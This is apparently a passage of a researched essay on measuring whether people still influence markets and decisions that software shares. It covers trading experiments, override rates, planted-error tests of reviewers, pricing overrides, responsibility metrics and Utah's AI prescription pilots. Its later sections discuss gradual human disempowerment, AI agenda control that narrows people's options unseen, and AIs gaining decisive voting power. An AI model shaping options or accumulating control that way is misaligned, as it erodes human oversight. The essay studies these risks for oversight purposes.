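None of these events removed people altogether. In New York, market-making firms kept trading from elsewhere, and investors rerouted their orders. When one broker has an outage, customers of other brokers can still trade.

In Chicago, Gousgounis and Onur followed individual traders through the closure. Those who also worked in the options pits, which stayed open, continued to trade some futures there as part of combined trades. The 2016 paper found no evidence that pit traders had moved to electronic trading. Customers who had already used both the pits and the electronic market stayed active, according to the 2018 paper.

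In these studies, the replacement x′ is "these people can't use this channel". A small effect could mean that the people have little influence on outcomes, or that they switched to another channel.

Short removals also leave little time to adapt. A permanent closure would probably have pushed the NYSE to let every investor send late closing orders electronically, which might have eliminated some of the harm from the nine-week closure. But the harm could also have grown. Brokers and clients had known one another for years before March 2020 and could presumably still telephone, but those relationships might have weakened during a longer closure. Programs that respond to human orders would also have had time to change, which could have reduced or increased the harm.

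Permanent removals give the market time to adapt, but the longer researchers wait, the more other things change and the less they can trust the comparison group. The tick size experiment ran for two years with random assignment, which is about as strong a design as a real market allows, but it did not remove any traders. To study a market with no people in it, researchers have to build an artificial one.

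## Experiments in markets built for the purpose

Researchers who build their own market decide what the asset is worth and who trades it. They can assign people and programs to trading roles at random, then run the market again without people. They can also remove the programs and observe how the other traders behave, whereas Brogaard and colleagues could not say how other Nasdaq traders would have behaved without high-frequency firms.

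Most of these experiments build on work that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a review for the British government, describes how Smith gave each buyer a secret maximum price and each seller a secret minimum, so he could calculate where the price should settle. When later researchers added trading programs, the programs usually earned more than the people. The review's own experiments suggest that speed was the main reason. The programs' advantage was much less clear when orders reached the market gradually instead of all at once.

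### One program among seven people

In *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023) had groups of eight traders buy and sell shares for 100 seconds at a time. Each share would pay either 20 or 80 units of experimental money, and a public announcement partway through revealed which. Five traders also received a bonus of 10 for every share they held at the end, so each sale to them from the other three created a gain of 10 for the buyer and seller to split.

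One of the three was a large trader who started with 12 of the 40 shares. A person played this role in a third of the groups, and one of two programs played it in the rest. The limit-order program continually offered to buy slightly below the share's expected value and to sell slightly above it. The market-order program waited for other traders' offers and accepted any with an expected profit. 220 people took part in 600 markets. Every group faced the same sequence of share values and announcement times, so luck with the news can't explain the differences between groups.

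| Large trader | Trades at efficient prices | Share of possible gains achieved | Change in the seven others' total payoff | Change in the large trader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 51% | 35% | – | – |
| Market-order program | 65% | 43% | −86 | +103 |
| Limit-order program | 75% | 60% | +2 | +50 |

An efficient price here is one that falls between the valuations of the two types of trader. The last column is the change in everyone's total payoff minus the change in the seven people's total payoff. The gap between 35 and 43 percent could be due to chance. Groups with a human large trader made about 25 trades per market, and neither program changed that number significantly.

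Both programs made prices more accurate, but the seven people as a group gained nothing from one and lost money to the other. The market-order program made most of its extra profit just after the announcement, by accepting offers that people had not yet had time to withdraw. Over the 20 rounds, people learned to leave fewer such offers in the order book. Less skilled traders earned more when a program was present, but at the expense of more skilled ones.

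For the counterfactual definition, the replacement x′ here is software in the large trader's role. Compared with that software, a human large trader did influence prices, by making them less accurate. This is partly a result of the design, because the limit-order program had the share's expected value and kept close to it. No trader had private information, so the people couldn't have known anything that wasn't also available to the program. The experiment therefore can't show whether software keeps human knowledge out of prices.

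### People who run their own robots

In *Humans in charge of trading robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues let participants decide when to use software. They ran 17 sessions with 137 people at the University of Melbourne and Monash University. In 13 of them, participants could launch simple robots and still trade by hand. Participants set each robot's price and chose whether it would post an offer at that price or wait for someone else's offer to reach it.

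The share paid a random dividend averaging 50 cents in each of 15 periods and was worthless afterwards. Its true value was therefore $7.50 at the start and fell by 50 cents a period. People in this kind of market usually push the price well above the true value before it crashes. The researchers expected robots to reduce this overpricing, because choosing a robot's price in advance should make people think about what the share is worth.

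The average pricing error was $1.79 per share in the manual sessions. With robots, it was $1.72 when owners could stop them at will, $2.09 when owners could not, and $1.61 when people paid a penalty for not launching one. None of these differences was statistically significant, although robots took part in most of the trades.

A plausible explanation is that the robots traded at prices their owners had picked, so the owners' mistakes affected the market anyway. Someone who counted only manual orders would have concluded that people were losing influence, even though the bubble still reflected their beliefs.

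The odds that a trade was part of a sudden crash were about two thirds lower if it involved a manual order. However, participants chose when to trade manually and may have done so at calmer moments. Participants who launched more robots earned more, but those who left a larger fraction of their orders to robots earned less. The dividends fixed the group's total earnings, so participants who earned more did so at the expense of others.

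The experiment also shows two weaknesses in studies of real exchanges. First, about 40 percent of the robots people launched were the waiting kind, which don't appear in trading records unless an offer triggers them. Second, variance ratio tests, a common way to look for mispricing when an asset's true value is unknown, gave the wrong answer when the researchers applied them in this experiment, where the true value was known.

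### Forecasting which studies replicate

Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, had people and agents bet on whether 30 published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. A contract paid $1 if the finding replicated. The markets ran in April 2023, before the results were public, and 97 researchers took part. The team had trained the agents, which were not language models, on 402 earlier replications, and each agent bet on papers that resembled a particular one of these.

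Everyone traded with an automated market maker, which set the price of a "will replicate" contract by a formula:

price = 1 / (1 + e^(−n/b))

Here n is the number of "will replicate" contracts that traders hold minus the number of "will not replicate" contracts, and b is the market's liquidity. If the price starts at 50 cents, a net purchase of ten "will replicate" contracts moves it to 52.5 cents when b is 100 and to 73 cents when b is 10.

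Each agent had $500 and each person had $25 per market. Since every trade was for a single contract, the agents' extra money mainly kept them from running out during the 12 hours. To balance the two groups' influence, the designers then adjusted b and the maximum number of agents that could trade in any one second. The designers therefore partly determined how much the people could move the price.

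The next table gives the average gap between the final price and the outcome. A perfect forecast would score 0, and a price of 50 cents on everything would score 0.5.

| Field | People alone | People and agents | Agents alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Economics | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Sociology | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Political science | – | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Education | – | 0.49 | 0.46 |
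| Marketing | – | 0.49 | 0.43 |

Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the mixed markets matched or beat the agents alone in most fields, but the final contract prices suggest that this result is less impressive than it sounds. The agents alone priced all 30 findings between 61 and 76 cents, though 13 failed to replicate. Their average error was 0.47, only slightly below the 0.48 that a fixed price of 67 cents would have produced.

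Adding people changed the final price by 11 cents on average and reduced the error to 0.45. The price moved closer to the truth for 18 of the 30 findings, not much better than chance. In the three fields that also had markets without agents, the markets with only people had an average error of 0.44, slightly lower than the mixed markets' 0.45.

So the people seem to have influenced the forecasts considerably, but there is little evidence that they improved them. The 11 cents could also include some chance variation, since the published prices come from one market of each kind per finding. Some participants never traded, which would have reduced the group's effect.

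### Slow traders and batch clearing

How much slow traders can contribute may also depend on how the market handles their orders. In a continuous market, a fast agent can buy at 50 cents and push the price to 56 before a slow trader's order arrives. A market with batch clearing collects orders for a while and fills them all at one price, perhaps 54 cents, so arriving first brings no advantage.

Chen and colleagues compared the two rules in their simulated market for dataset releases. Each simulation had twenty traders with agents and ten slow traders, who acted in only 30 percent of the steps and knew only their own private signals. Across 40 simulated worlds, the slow traders lost an average of 3.4 units under the other rule and made an average of 9.2 under batch clearing. Batch clearing also brought prices closer to the best estimate possible from all the evidence.

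Without slow traders, the two rules produced the same prices. The gain in accuracy therefore depended on slow traders, perhaps because batch clearing let more of their private information reach the price.

When Claude models read the news in six of these worlds, batch clearing still improved the market's overall score but left the slow traders about 0.8 units worse off. Claude's forecasts were more moderate than those of the original agents, so its agents had not been trading far ahead of the slow traders. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers recorded Claude's forecasts once and reused them under both rules.

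The slow traders were software too, and the benefit depends on the assumption that agents always act first in continuous trading. The comparison is worth repeating with people as the slow traders, especially since some real investors already seem to prefer batches. Chen and colleagues cite figures for large companies' shares on Euronext Amsterdam, where the proportion of trading on others' behalf that went through the continuous order book fell from 65 percent to under 45 percent between 2020 and 2025, as investors moved to the closing auction.

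At high enough speeds, people may not be able to trade with software at all. The Government Office for Science's *Computer trading* describes how, above a certain speed, a market suddenly changes to one where all transactions are between robots. Cartlidge and Cliff (2013), in *Evidencing the “Robot Phase Transition” in Human-agent Experimental Financial Markets*, looked for this change in laboratory markets with human traders.

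### Markets with no people in them

Measuring what people add to a market also requires knowing what agents do by themselves. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave three language-model agents different pieces of private information that together determined whether a contract would pay out. The agents then traded, and each could try to infer what the others knew from price movements. In the two easier versions of the puzzle, the median market ended with a probability close to 1 for the right answer. That probability was 0.73 in the third version and 0.5, no better than guessing, in the hardest. In every version, some markets ended with a high probability for a wrong answer.

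Prices in markets made up of people also leave out a lot of private information. Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, used experiments in which they knew exactly what each trader had been told. Prices reflected nearly all of the public information but less than half of the private information. These experiments are too different from the ones with agents to show whether agents or people do better, but the ones with agents show that private information can reach a price with no people present.

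Agents also produce bubbles when no people are trading. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026), language-model agents traded a share that was always worth 14 units. They predicted that recent price rises would continue, and they sold winning shares more readily than losing ones, as human investors often do. The bubbles were larger when prompts encouraged these habits and smaller when prompts discouraged them. A bubble is therefore not evidence that people are trading, although whoever writes the agents' prompts can influence its size.

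Agents do not always trade like people. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) repeated Smith's original experiment with language models and found that prices never fully settled at the expected level and varied more than they do with human traders. Researchers who use agents as cheap substitutes for people could easily draw the wrong conclusions about how people behave.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) comes closest to an experiment that varies the human share. It gradually replaced programs that bought and sold at random with language-model agents, and the average pricing error fell steadily as the agents' share rose. Most people trade better than random programs, so the result may not hold when agents replace people.

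### A worked experiment

None of these studies both varied the number of human traders from none to all and gave them information that the agents lacked. In a design that does both, ten traders start with equal amounts of money and shares. Before trading begins, a coin toss decides whether every share will pay $60 or $40 at the end. Two traders learn the result. The others know only that the two values are equally likely, so the price should stay near $50 if none of the information gets out.

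In the main version, the two informed traders are people. The researcher fills the other eight seats with people or agents, and chance decides how many of each, so the human share runs from 20 to 100 percent. In a second version, two agents receive the information instead, and the human share runs from 0 to 80 percent. For each version and each share, the researcher calculates

fraction reaching the price = (average final price after heads − average final price after tails) / $20

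The coin meets the conditions for an intervention, so this difference measures influence. Invented results might look like this, with the prices taken from the main version:

| People among the ten traders | Price after heads | Price after tails | Fraction reaching the price from two people | Fraction reaching the price from two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | 60% |
| 2 | $51.00 | $49.00 | 10% | 60% |
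| 6 | $53.00 | $47.00 | 30% | 55% |
| 10 | $54.50 | $45.50 | 45% | – |

With only people in the market, the price reflects 45 percent of the signal, in line with Page and Siemroth's finding. As agents replace the other traders, the two informed people's information affects the price less and less, but agents with the same information still move it. The agents might be trading against the people, or the people might be too slow to act on what they know. The number of informed traders can't explain the decline, because it is always two.

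People would count as merely watching, even while trading throughout, if their information had almost no effect on the final price but the same information did affect it when agents held it. If the information had almost no effect when agents held it either, the market would be bad at using private information in general. If it affected the price as much when people held it as when agents did, people would have influence but software could replace them.

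The researcher should decide in advance what "almost no effect" means, for example that the whole 95 percent confidence interval is below 10 percent. Meeting that standard takes many markets. If final prices vary by $8 for reasons unrelated to the coin, 200 independent markets give an estimate accurate to within about 11 percentage points, and 800 to within about 5.5. Corgnet and colleagues ran 200 markets for each type of large trader, but with only ten groups of people per type, so their markets were not fully independent.

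The number of people in a market may also be a poor guide to how much of the trading they do. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, ran markets with five agents from each of three model families. Adding an explanation to news of layoffs raised one family's share of the orders from 17.5 to 57.4 percent, though its share of the agents stayed at one third. The worked experiment should therefore record people's share of the orders. It should also record the price every second, in case people's information moves it only briefly.

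People can also influence a market through what they want, even if they have no special knowledge. To test this, the researcher could set the share's value at $50 and use the coin to decide whether two people receive a $10 bonus for each share they hold at the end. Agents who know the share is worth $50 might sell these two people as many shares as they want at about that price. The two would then have influenced who owns the shares but not the price, and they would probably be happy with that result.

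### Small stakes and ageing agents

Participants in Corgnet and colleagues' experiment earned an average of $28 for about 90 minutes, including $7 for showing up. In a real market, people might think harder because their savings are at stake, and they would have more than a few minutes to learn how the programs behave. For both reasons, a laboratory experiment could understate their influence. But a trader in a market of ten has a tenth of the money, which gives each person far more influence than a saver has on a real exchange. Comparisons between versions of an experiment are therefore more trustworthy than the size of any one effect.

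Most of the traders in these experiments were students, but Corgnet and colleagues report that finance professionals produce the same kinds of bubbles in the laboratory. This suggests that the results may also apply to how professionals trade on information they are given. In real markets, though, much of professionals' advantage comes from finding information themselves. The worked experiment gives people their information, so it can test whether human knowledge affects the price but not whether people still have knowledge that software lacks.

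The agents change much faster than the people do. Galanis ran the first markets in January 2026 and repeated some of them in April with three newer models. The newer models did better on the three easier puzzles. On the hardest puzzle they did no better overall, but more of their failures were prices near 0.5 and fewer were confident mistakes. The agents in the replication markets were three years old when the results came out.

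Results from markets with only human traders stay valid longer than results from mixed markets. Asparouhova and colleagues ran just four manual sessions because decades of earlier experiments had found the same pattern. Mixed markets need new participants whenever the agents change, because people adapt to the software they trade with and replaying their old orders would not capture that adaptation.

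## Human approval and veto where there is no order flow

Outside exchanges, software often proposes an action and a person approves, changes or rejects it. For example, a doctor signs a prescription that a program drafted, or a shop manager accepts a suggested price. There is no order flow to study, but there is usually a log of what the software proposed and what the person did.

The simplest measure from such a log is the override rate, the share of automated recommendations that a human reviewer changes or rejects. A reviewer who accepts 990 of 1,000 recommendations unchanged has an override rate of 1 percent. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the research institute RAND, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI as a sign of whether they are losing control. But a low rate can mean that the software is good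 or that the reviewer isn't checking its recommendations.

### Planting errors

One way to tell these apart is to slip in cases that the reviewer ought to reject, as Krueger suggested. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 ordinary cases and 50 planted errors:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases approved | 990 | 990 |
| Planted errors caught | 5 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Real errors implied among the ordinary cases | About 100 | About 10 |
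| Real errors let through | About 90 | Fewer than 1 |

The last two rows assume that all ten ordinary rejections were correct and that real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones. Reviewer A catches 10 percent of errors, so ten catches imply about 100 errors. Reviewer B has the same override rate, but B's is low because the software rarely makes mistakes.

With only 50 planted errors, A's true catch rate could be from about 4 to 21 percent. Someone should also check the ten rejections, because if they were all false alarms, they can't be used to estimate how many errors the software makes. Still, A is not rejecting cases at random, because a reviewer who rejected a random 1 percent of cases would catch five or more planted errors less than once in 5,000 tries.

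The planted errors have to be realistic. If they are absurd, such as a dose a hundred times too high, the catch rate will overstate how well the reviewer catches real errors. Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully, which also inflates the rate. But a well-disguised test can show whether a reviewer who has never used a veto would use it when needed.

A reply to *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that such tests focus on failures that are expected and easy to define. They also ignore institutional reasons for not acting. A reviewer may notice a problem and keep quiet for fear of liability, or the organisation may take weeks to respond to a correct warning.

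The test can account for slowness fairly easily by recording whether anyone stopped the planted error in time instead of whether the reviewer flagged it. If A flags five errors and the company stops only two before they take effect, the relevant catch rate is 4 percent. Fear of liability is harder to test, because the company doesn't lose a client when it rejects a planted case.

### What happens when managers override prices

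A company can test whether overrides improve ordinary decisions, which planted errors don't show, by blocking some overrides at random and seeing what changes. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer where three of the four researchers worked.

Zalando's software chooses a discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who specialise in areas such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace it with a larger discount, which then applies in every country. These overrides covered about 7 percent of daily prices but 15 percent of revenue. Other managers approve the overrides in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check only the overall level of discounts, so their approval is no evidence that a second person checked any particular price.

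The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries, and the category managers did not know it was happening. To limit the risk to the business, it blocked only overrides that a forecast had ranked in the worse half. The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked overrides of all kinds. The table shows how blocking affected products that would otherwise have had an override.

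| | Worse half of overrides, 15 days | All overrides, 13 days |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Sales | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No clear change |

The managers therefore had a large influence on prices and sales, but on average no detectable influence on profit. But in the second experiment, blocking the overrides that the forecast had ranked in the better half reduced profit, so some of the managers' judgements did improve it.

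Two weeks may also be too short to judge overrides fairly. Category managers often discount a product because it is overstocked, and clothes that don't sell this month may need a larger discount next month. Overrides also affect later recommendations. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a summary of work by Maxime Cohen and three co-authors, points out that they change the sales data from which the algorithm learns.

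At Zalando, the software's price takes effect unless a manager intervenes. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studied nine hotels where the old price instead stayed in place until a manager changed it. The software changed its recommendation for a given room and date about once a week, but managers changed the actual price only about once every 35 days. When they did, they set exactly the recommended price 84 percent of the time.

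The hotels' override rate therefore depends on whether ignoring a recommendation counts as rejecting it. The rate is over 80 percent if it does, and 16 percent if we count only the occasions when a manager changed a price. In *Sharpen Your Pricing Skills*, a presentation for the hotel industry, Mohammed and Denizci Guillet (2025) put the rate for hotel pricing systems at over 40 percent. Override rates from different companies are comparable only if they are calculated with the same treatment of inaction.

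Garcia and colleagues then fitted a model of how managers decide, in which the algorithm's information explained only 4 to 36 percent of the variation in the best price, depending on the hotel. The manager could in principle have supplied the remaining information, but most of the hotels were family-run, and pricing was a small part of the manager's week. Compared with never changing a price, the managers' decisions reduced the losses from wrong prices by only 1 to 3 percent, while handing pricing over to the algorithm would have reduced them by 4 to 36 percent. These figures come from a model, so they are weaker evidence than Zalando's experiments, but they suggest that people can lose influence simply because they are busy.

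The model also implies that the software's recommended changes were exaggerated by about 20 percent to get slow managers to act. If so, the managers were influencing the recommendations even while ignoring them, and the exaggeration would disappear if they gave up their right to decide.

A right to override can also lead people to delegate more. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants handed pricing to an algorithm more often when they could override it than when the choice was binding. Prices were lower in both cases than when people set all prices themselves.

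### The person's share of the uncertainty

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, estimate the person's contribution from information theory. They call it responsibility, but they mean a causal contribution, not blame. The formula is

responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome and Y is everything the software observed, concluded and recommended. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For an outcome that happens with probability p, it is

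H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has none. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains after learning what the software did. Responsibility is 0 if the software's output fully determines the outcome, and 1 if knowing the output doesn't help predict it.

Suppose a program recommends approving half of a bank's loan applications and rejecting the other half. A reviewer overrides one in ten recommendations of each kind. Half of the applications still end in approval, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The final decision matches the recommendation 90 percent of the time, so knowing the recommendation leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the decision. Dividing this by H(Z) gives the reviewer's responsibility, 47 percent. The next table repeats the calculation for other reviewers.

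| What the reviewer does | Override rate | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0% | 0% |
| Overrides one in 100 | 1% | 8% |
| Overrides one in ten | 10% | 47% |
| Ignores the software and tosses a coin | 50% | 100% |
| Reverses every recommendation | 100% | 0% |

The measure handles the last two rows poorly. It assigns full responsibility to the coin-tosser, who exercises no judgement. It assigns none to the reviewer who reverses every recommendation, because the recommendation predicts the outcome perfectly, even though every decision would have been the opposite without this reviewer. If the replacement x′ is to accept the recommendation, the counterfactual definition gives this reviewer maximum influence.

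The measure can also change a lot depending on which cases are counted. Suppose the program receives 2,000 applications, rejects 1,000 by itself and sends the rest to Reviewer A with a recommendation to approve. A approves 990 of them. If nothing in the software's data predicts which ten A will reject, A's responsibility is 100 percent for the 1,000 forwarded cases but only 4 percent for all 2,000 applications. The 100 percent figure is a share of a very small uncertainty, so anyone who reports the ratio should also report H(Z).

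Douer and Meyer avoid some of these problems with a model that assumes a rational person who knows how good the software is. They apply it to a weapon system in which software classifies objects as targets or harmless and a person decides whether to fire. If the software is more than twice as good as the person at telling the two apart, the person's responsibility falls below 20 percent. If it is three times as good, the person's responsibility is close to zero, even though the person makes the final decision on every shot. The person's responsibility rises to between 40 and 50 percent when the person and the software's designers disagree strongly about the costs of different mistakes.

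This is a good argument against assuming that a required signature gives people control. However, the model ignores time, so its result is the same whether a person must approve each shot or may only stop it. The hotel case suggests that busy people behave very differently under those two rules.

The 2018 paper did not test the model on people, but Douer and Meyer later did in two laboratory experiments, in which participants classified items with help from systems of varying quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with how much the participants actually contributed. The main exception was that people who were bad at the task relied too little on systems that were much better at it. These results support the model for short, repetitive tasks, but they are weak evidence that it applies to overworked managers.

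### Counting who could decide

Groups make many important decisions. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, measure people's position in these groups by counting decisive coalitions, the sets of members who can settle a matter if they agree. A coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their membership.

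Take a committee of five people that decides by majority. Any three of them can settle a matter, which makes ten minimal coalitions. Now AI members join, each with one vote:

| Members | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | Made up only of people | Made up only of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 people, 2 AI | 4 | 35 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 people, 4 AI | 5 | 126 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 people, 5 AI | 6 | 210 | 0 | 0 |
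| 5 people, 6 AI | 6 | 462 | 0 | 1 |

With four AI members, the people can still decide everything if they all agree. With five, they no longer can, but they can still block a proposal together. With six, they can't block one either. Their share of the votes declines smoothly from 100 to 45 percent, so the coalition counts better show when they lose each of these powers.

Moon and Boudreaux call this route AI enfranchisement. Another route is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. If two of the original five people leave and nobody replaces them, every coalition is still made up only of humans, but it now takes two people to decide instead of three.

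The third route is agenda control, in which AI shapes the options that people see. Boudreaux describes it as practically invisible. Suppose the five committee members choose a building contractor from 20 bids, but software first cuts the list to three. Any three members can still pick any of the remaining bids. There are still ten minimal coalitions, all of them human, so the metrics don't detect the software's influence.

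If we count all 20 bids as options, we can see the loss of influence, because no group of members can choose any of the 17 bids the software left out. The model can therefore represent agenda control, but only if we know what was left out. Even then, we can't tell from the counts whether the omission changed the outcome, because the committee might have rejected those 17 bids anyway.

An experiment could test whether the software's shortlist affects the committee's decisions. In half of its meetings, chosen at random, the committee would also see two bids drawn at random from those the software had removed. If the members chose a restored bid in 30 percent of those meetings, the shortlist would clearly be affecting their decisions. Barton and colleagues estimated that the cut-off in a list of gainers nearly doubled how often trading agents picked an asset, which suggests that such effects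 can be large, at least for software.

Coalition counts also measure people's capacity to affect a vote, not how they use it. If three of the five people always vote as an AI adviser suggests, the counts stay the same. Planting a bad proposal among the adviser's suggestions would better test whether they use their own judgment.

The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from it: the AIs would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly. But a committee of five people who must all agree also has only one minimal coalition, so a count of one is alarming only if AI makes up most or all of the coalition.

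### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is running two trials that loosen doctors' control over software in planned stages. In the first, software from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors review its output in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000.

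The second trial began on 5 October 2026 and lets software from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, a physician checks each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. For about the next 500 patients, a physician checks each prescription after the software has issued it. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes a third stage, in which physicians check a weekly sample.

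Here is what could happen to the physicians' influence over the three stages, with invented percentages:

| Stage | Prescriptions checked | Errors spotted when checked | Spotted errors corrected in time | Errors prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check before issue | 100% | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Check after issue | 100% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Weekly sample | 10% | 60% | 50% | 3% |

If the software makes errors at a constant rate, the override rate among checked prescriptions stays the same in all three stages, but the share of errors that physicians prevent falls by a factor of 20. The sample could still have a larger effect if the company used the results to improve the software. A useful report would therefore include how long each correction took, whether the patient had already used the drug, and what the company changed as a result.

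The reports on the renewal trial should also show how often physicians agree with the software. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires these figures monthly, with separate figures for renewals the software accepts and renewals it denies. A combined figure could hide frequent disagreement about denials. If the software accepts 900 requests and denies 100, and physicians agree with 99 percent of the acceptances but only 60 percent of the denials, overall agreement is still about 95 percent. The acne trial has mandatory reporting too, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets the company share anonymised patient data with outside auditors for statistical checks. The office's director told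 KSL that the company's monthly reports include information such as the number of patients and the outcomes it has observed. Patient numbers and outcomes alone couldn't show whether the physicians changed anything.

TechTarget reported that physicians review every recommendation the software makes in the first phase of the renewal trial. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy after about three months, reported that disagreements between physicians and the software ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. This is as ambiguous as a low override rate, because physicians who weren't looking closely would also have missed any serious errors. An outside team had also tried to make the software fail and found possible weaknesses, but that did not test the physicians.

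To test the physicians, the companies could add fictional patients whose records contain a reason to refuse the drug. They could also hide the software's recommendation from physicians in a random half of real cases. If physicians agreed with the software 98 percent of the time when they saw its recommendation and 85 percent when they did not, the recommendation probably swayed them in about 13 percent of cases.

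The planned stages also allow a comparison of the prescriptions that reached pharmacies just before and just after the check moved. But the first stage of the acne trial has only 100 patients. Even if physicians changed none of those patients' prescriptions, the true rate of changes could be as high as 3 percent, and that 3 percent might include all the dangerous prescriptions.

Other people have a say over the trials as a whole. Under the draft agreement, either the state office or Doctronic can end the renewal trial at any time and for any reason. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about that trial. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and the trial went on. KSL reported that board members did help develop the acne trial. Comparing Nolla's first proposal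 with the final agreement would show whether the company made any of the changes they asked for.

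## Indicators that could warn of human irrelevance in other sectors

Planted errors and blocked overrides show whether people influence a decision now, but a warning has to come before people lose the influence they need to act on it. The argument for such a warning comes largely from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Position* discusses a risk they call gradual disempowerment.

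### The gradual disempowerment argument

Economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this partly to people voting, shopping and protesting, and partly to these systems needing people to do the work. A government funded by income tax has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and one that relies on soldiers has to worry about whether they will obey. Once AI does most of the work and the fighting, those reasons fade. A later post by Kulveit, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, argues that society's systems serve people mainly because people are useful to them.

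People can become irrelevant without any AI seizing power, as companies and ministries each hand over tasks that software does better or more cheaply. Changes in one area can also speed up changes in another. For example, a firm that earns more with fewer workers can spend more on lobbying, and the resulting laws may let it replace more workers.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures of human disempowerment for each area. For the economy, these include labour's share of income and the fraction of major company decisions that AI mostly makes. For culture, they suggest the proportion of popular content that comes from AI, and for politics, the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it. Some of these measures track how much people use AI, and Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, later criticised many proposed indicators for doing this. In *A few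 quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, he suggested supplementing them with interviews of the people who use AI in each sector.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that all of the mechanism's feedback runs one way, with each loss of influence leading to further losses and nobody successfully fighting back. People have fought back before, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise, and that the United States, China and the European Union will probably take different paths. He accepts that some of these paths could still end in disempowerment.

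No reply to Jedlička seems to have appeared, but the original paper anticipated part of the objection by suggesting that AI-equipped security forces could hold off a revolt. The machine-breakers are evidence for both sides, since they did organise, but by Jedlička's own account their direct impact was often short-lived. People can only resist a change they have noticed, so if Jedlička is right that resistance matters, good indicators would make timely resistance more likely.

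*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects instead that people would still own the capital. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to human owners, so the more likely result is that a few people hold most of the power. The paper also suggests that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

Defenders of the argument reply that owners depend on a state to enforce their property rights, and that people can receive income in their name without having any say over it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't decide how to spend the money. Sceptics reasonably answer that English kings lost their say through a civil war, a beheading and an overthrow, all of which people noticed at the time. On both accounts most people lose influence, so average influence across humanity could stay high even if nearly everyone had become irrelevant.

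### What a useful indicator has to do

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), people who survive are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it. An indicator should therefore warn people while they can still regain their influence, and preferably before they have lost much of it.

An indicator should change when human influence changes, not just when the use of AI does. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, makes the related point that deferring to an AI is not in itself a sign of disempowerment. For example, a doctor who usually follows good software may still overrule it when it matters.

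An indicator should also be hard to manipulate. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as the military and critical infrastructure, but a company could meet such a minimum by hiring people who approve everything. Finally, the indicator should be measurable at a reasonable cost and in the same way each year.

The table rates six candidates. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has tested these indicators against sectors known to have lost human influence.

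| Candidate | Moves early? | Responds to influence? | Hard to manipulate? | Easy to measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human share of activity | Often | Poorly | No | Yes |
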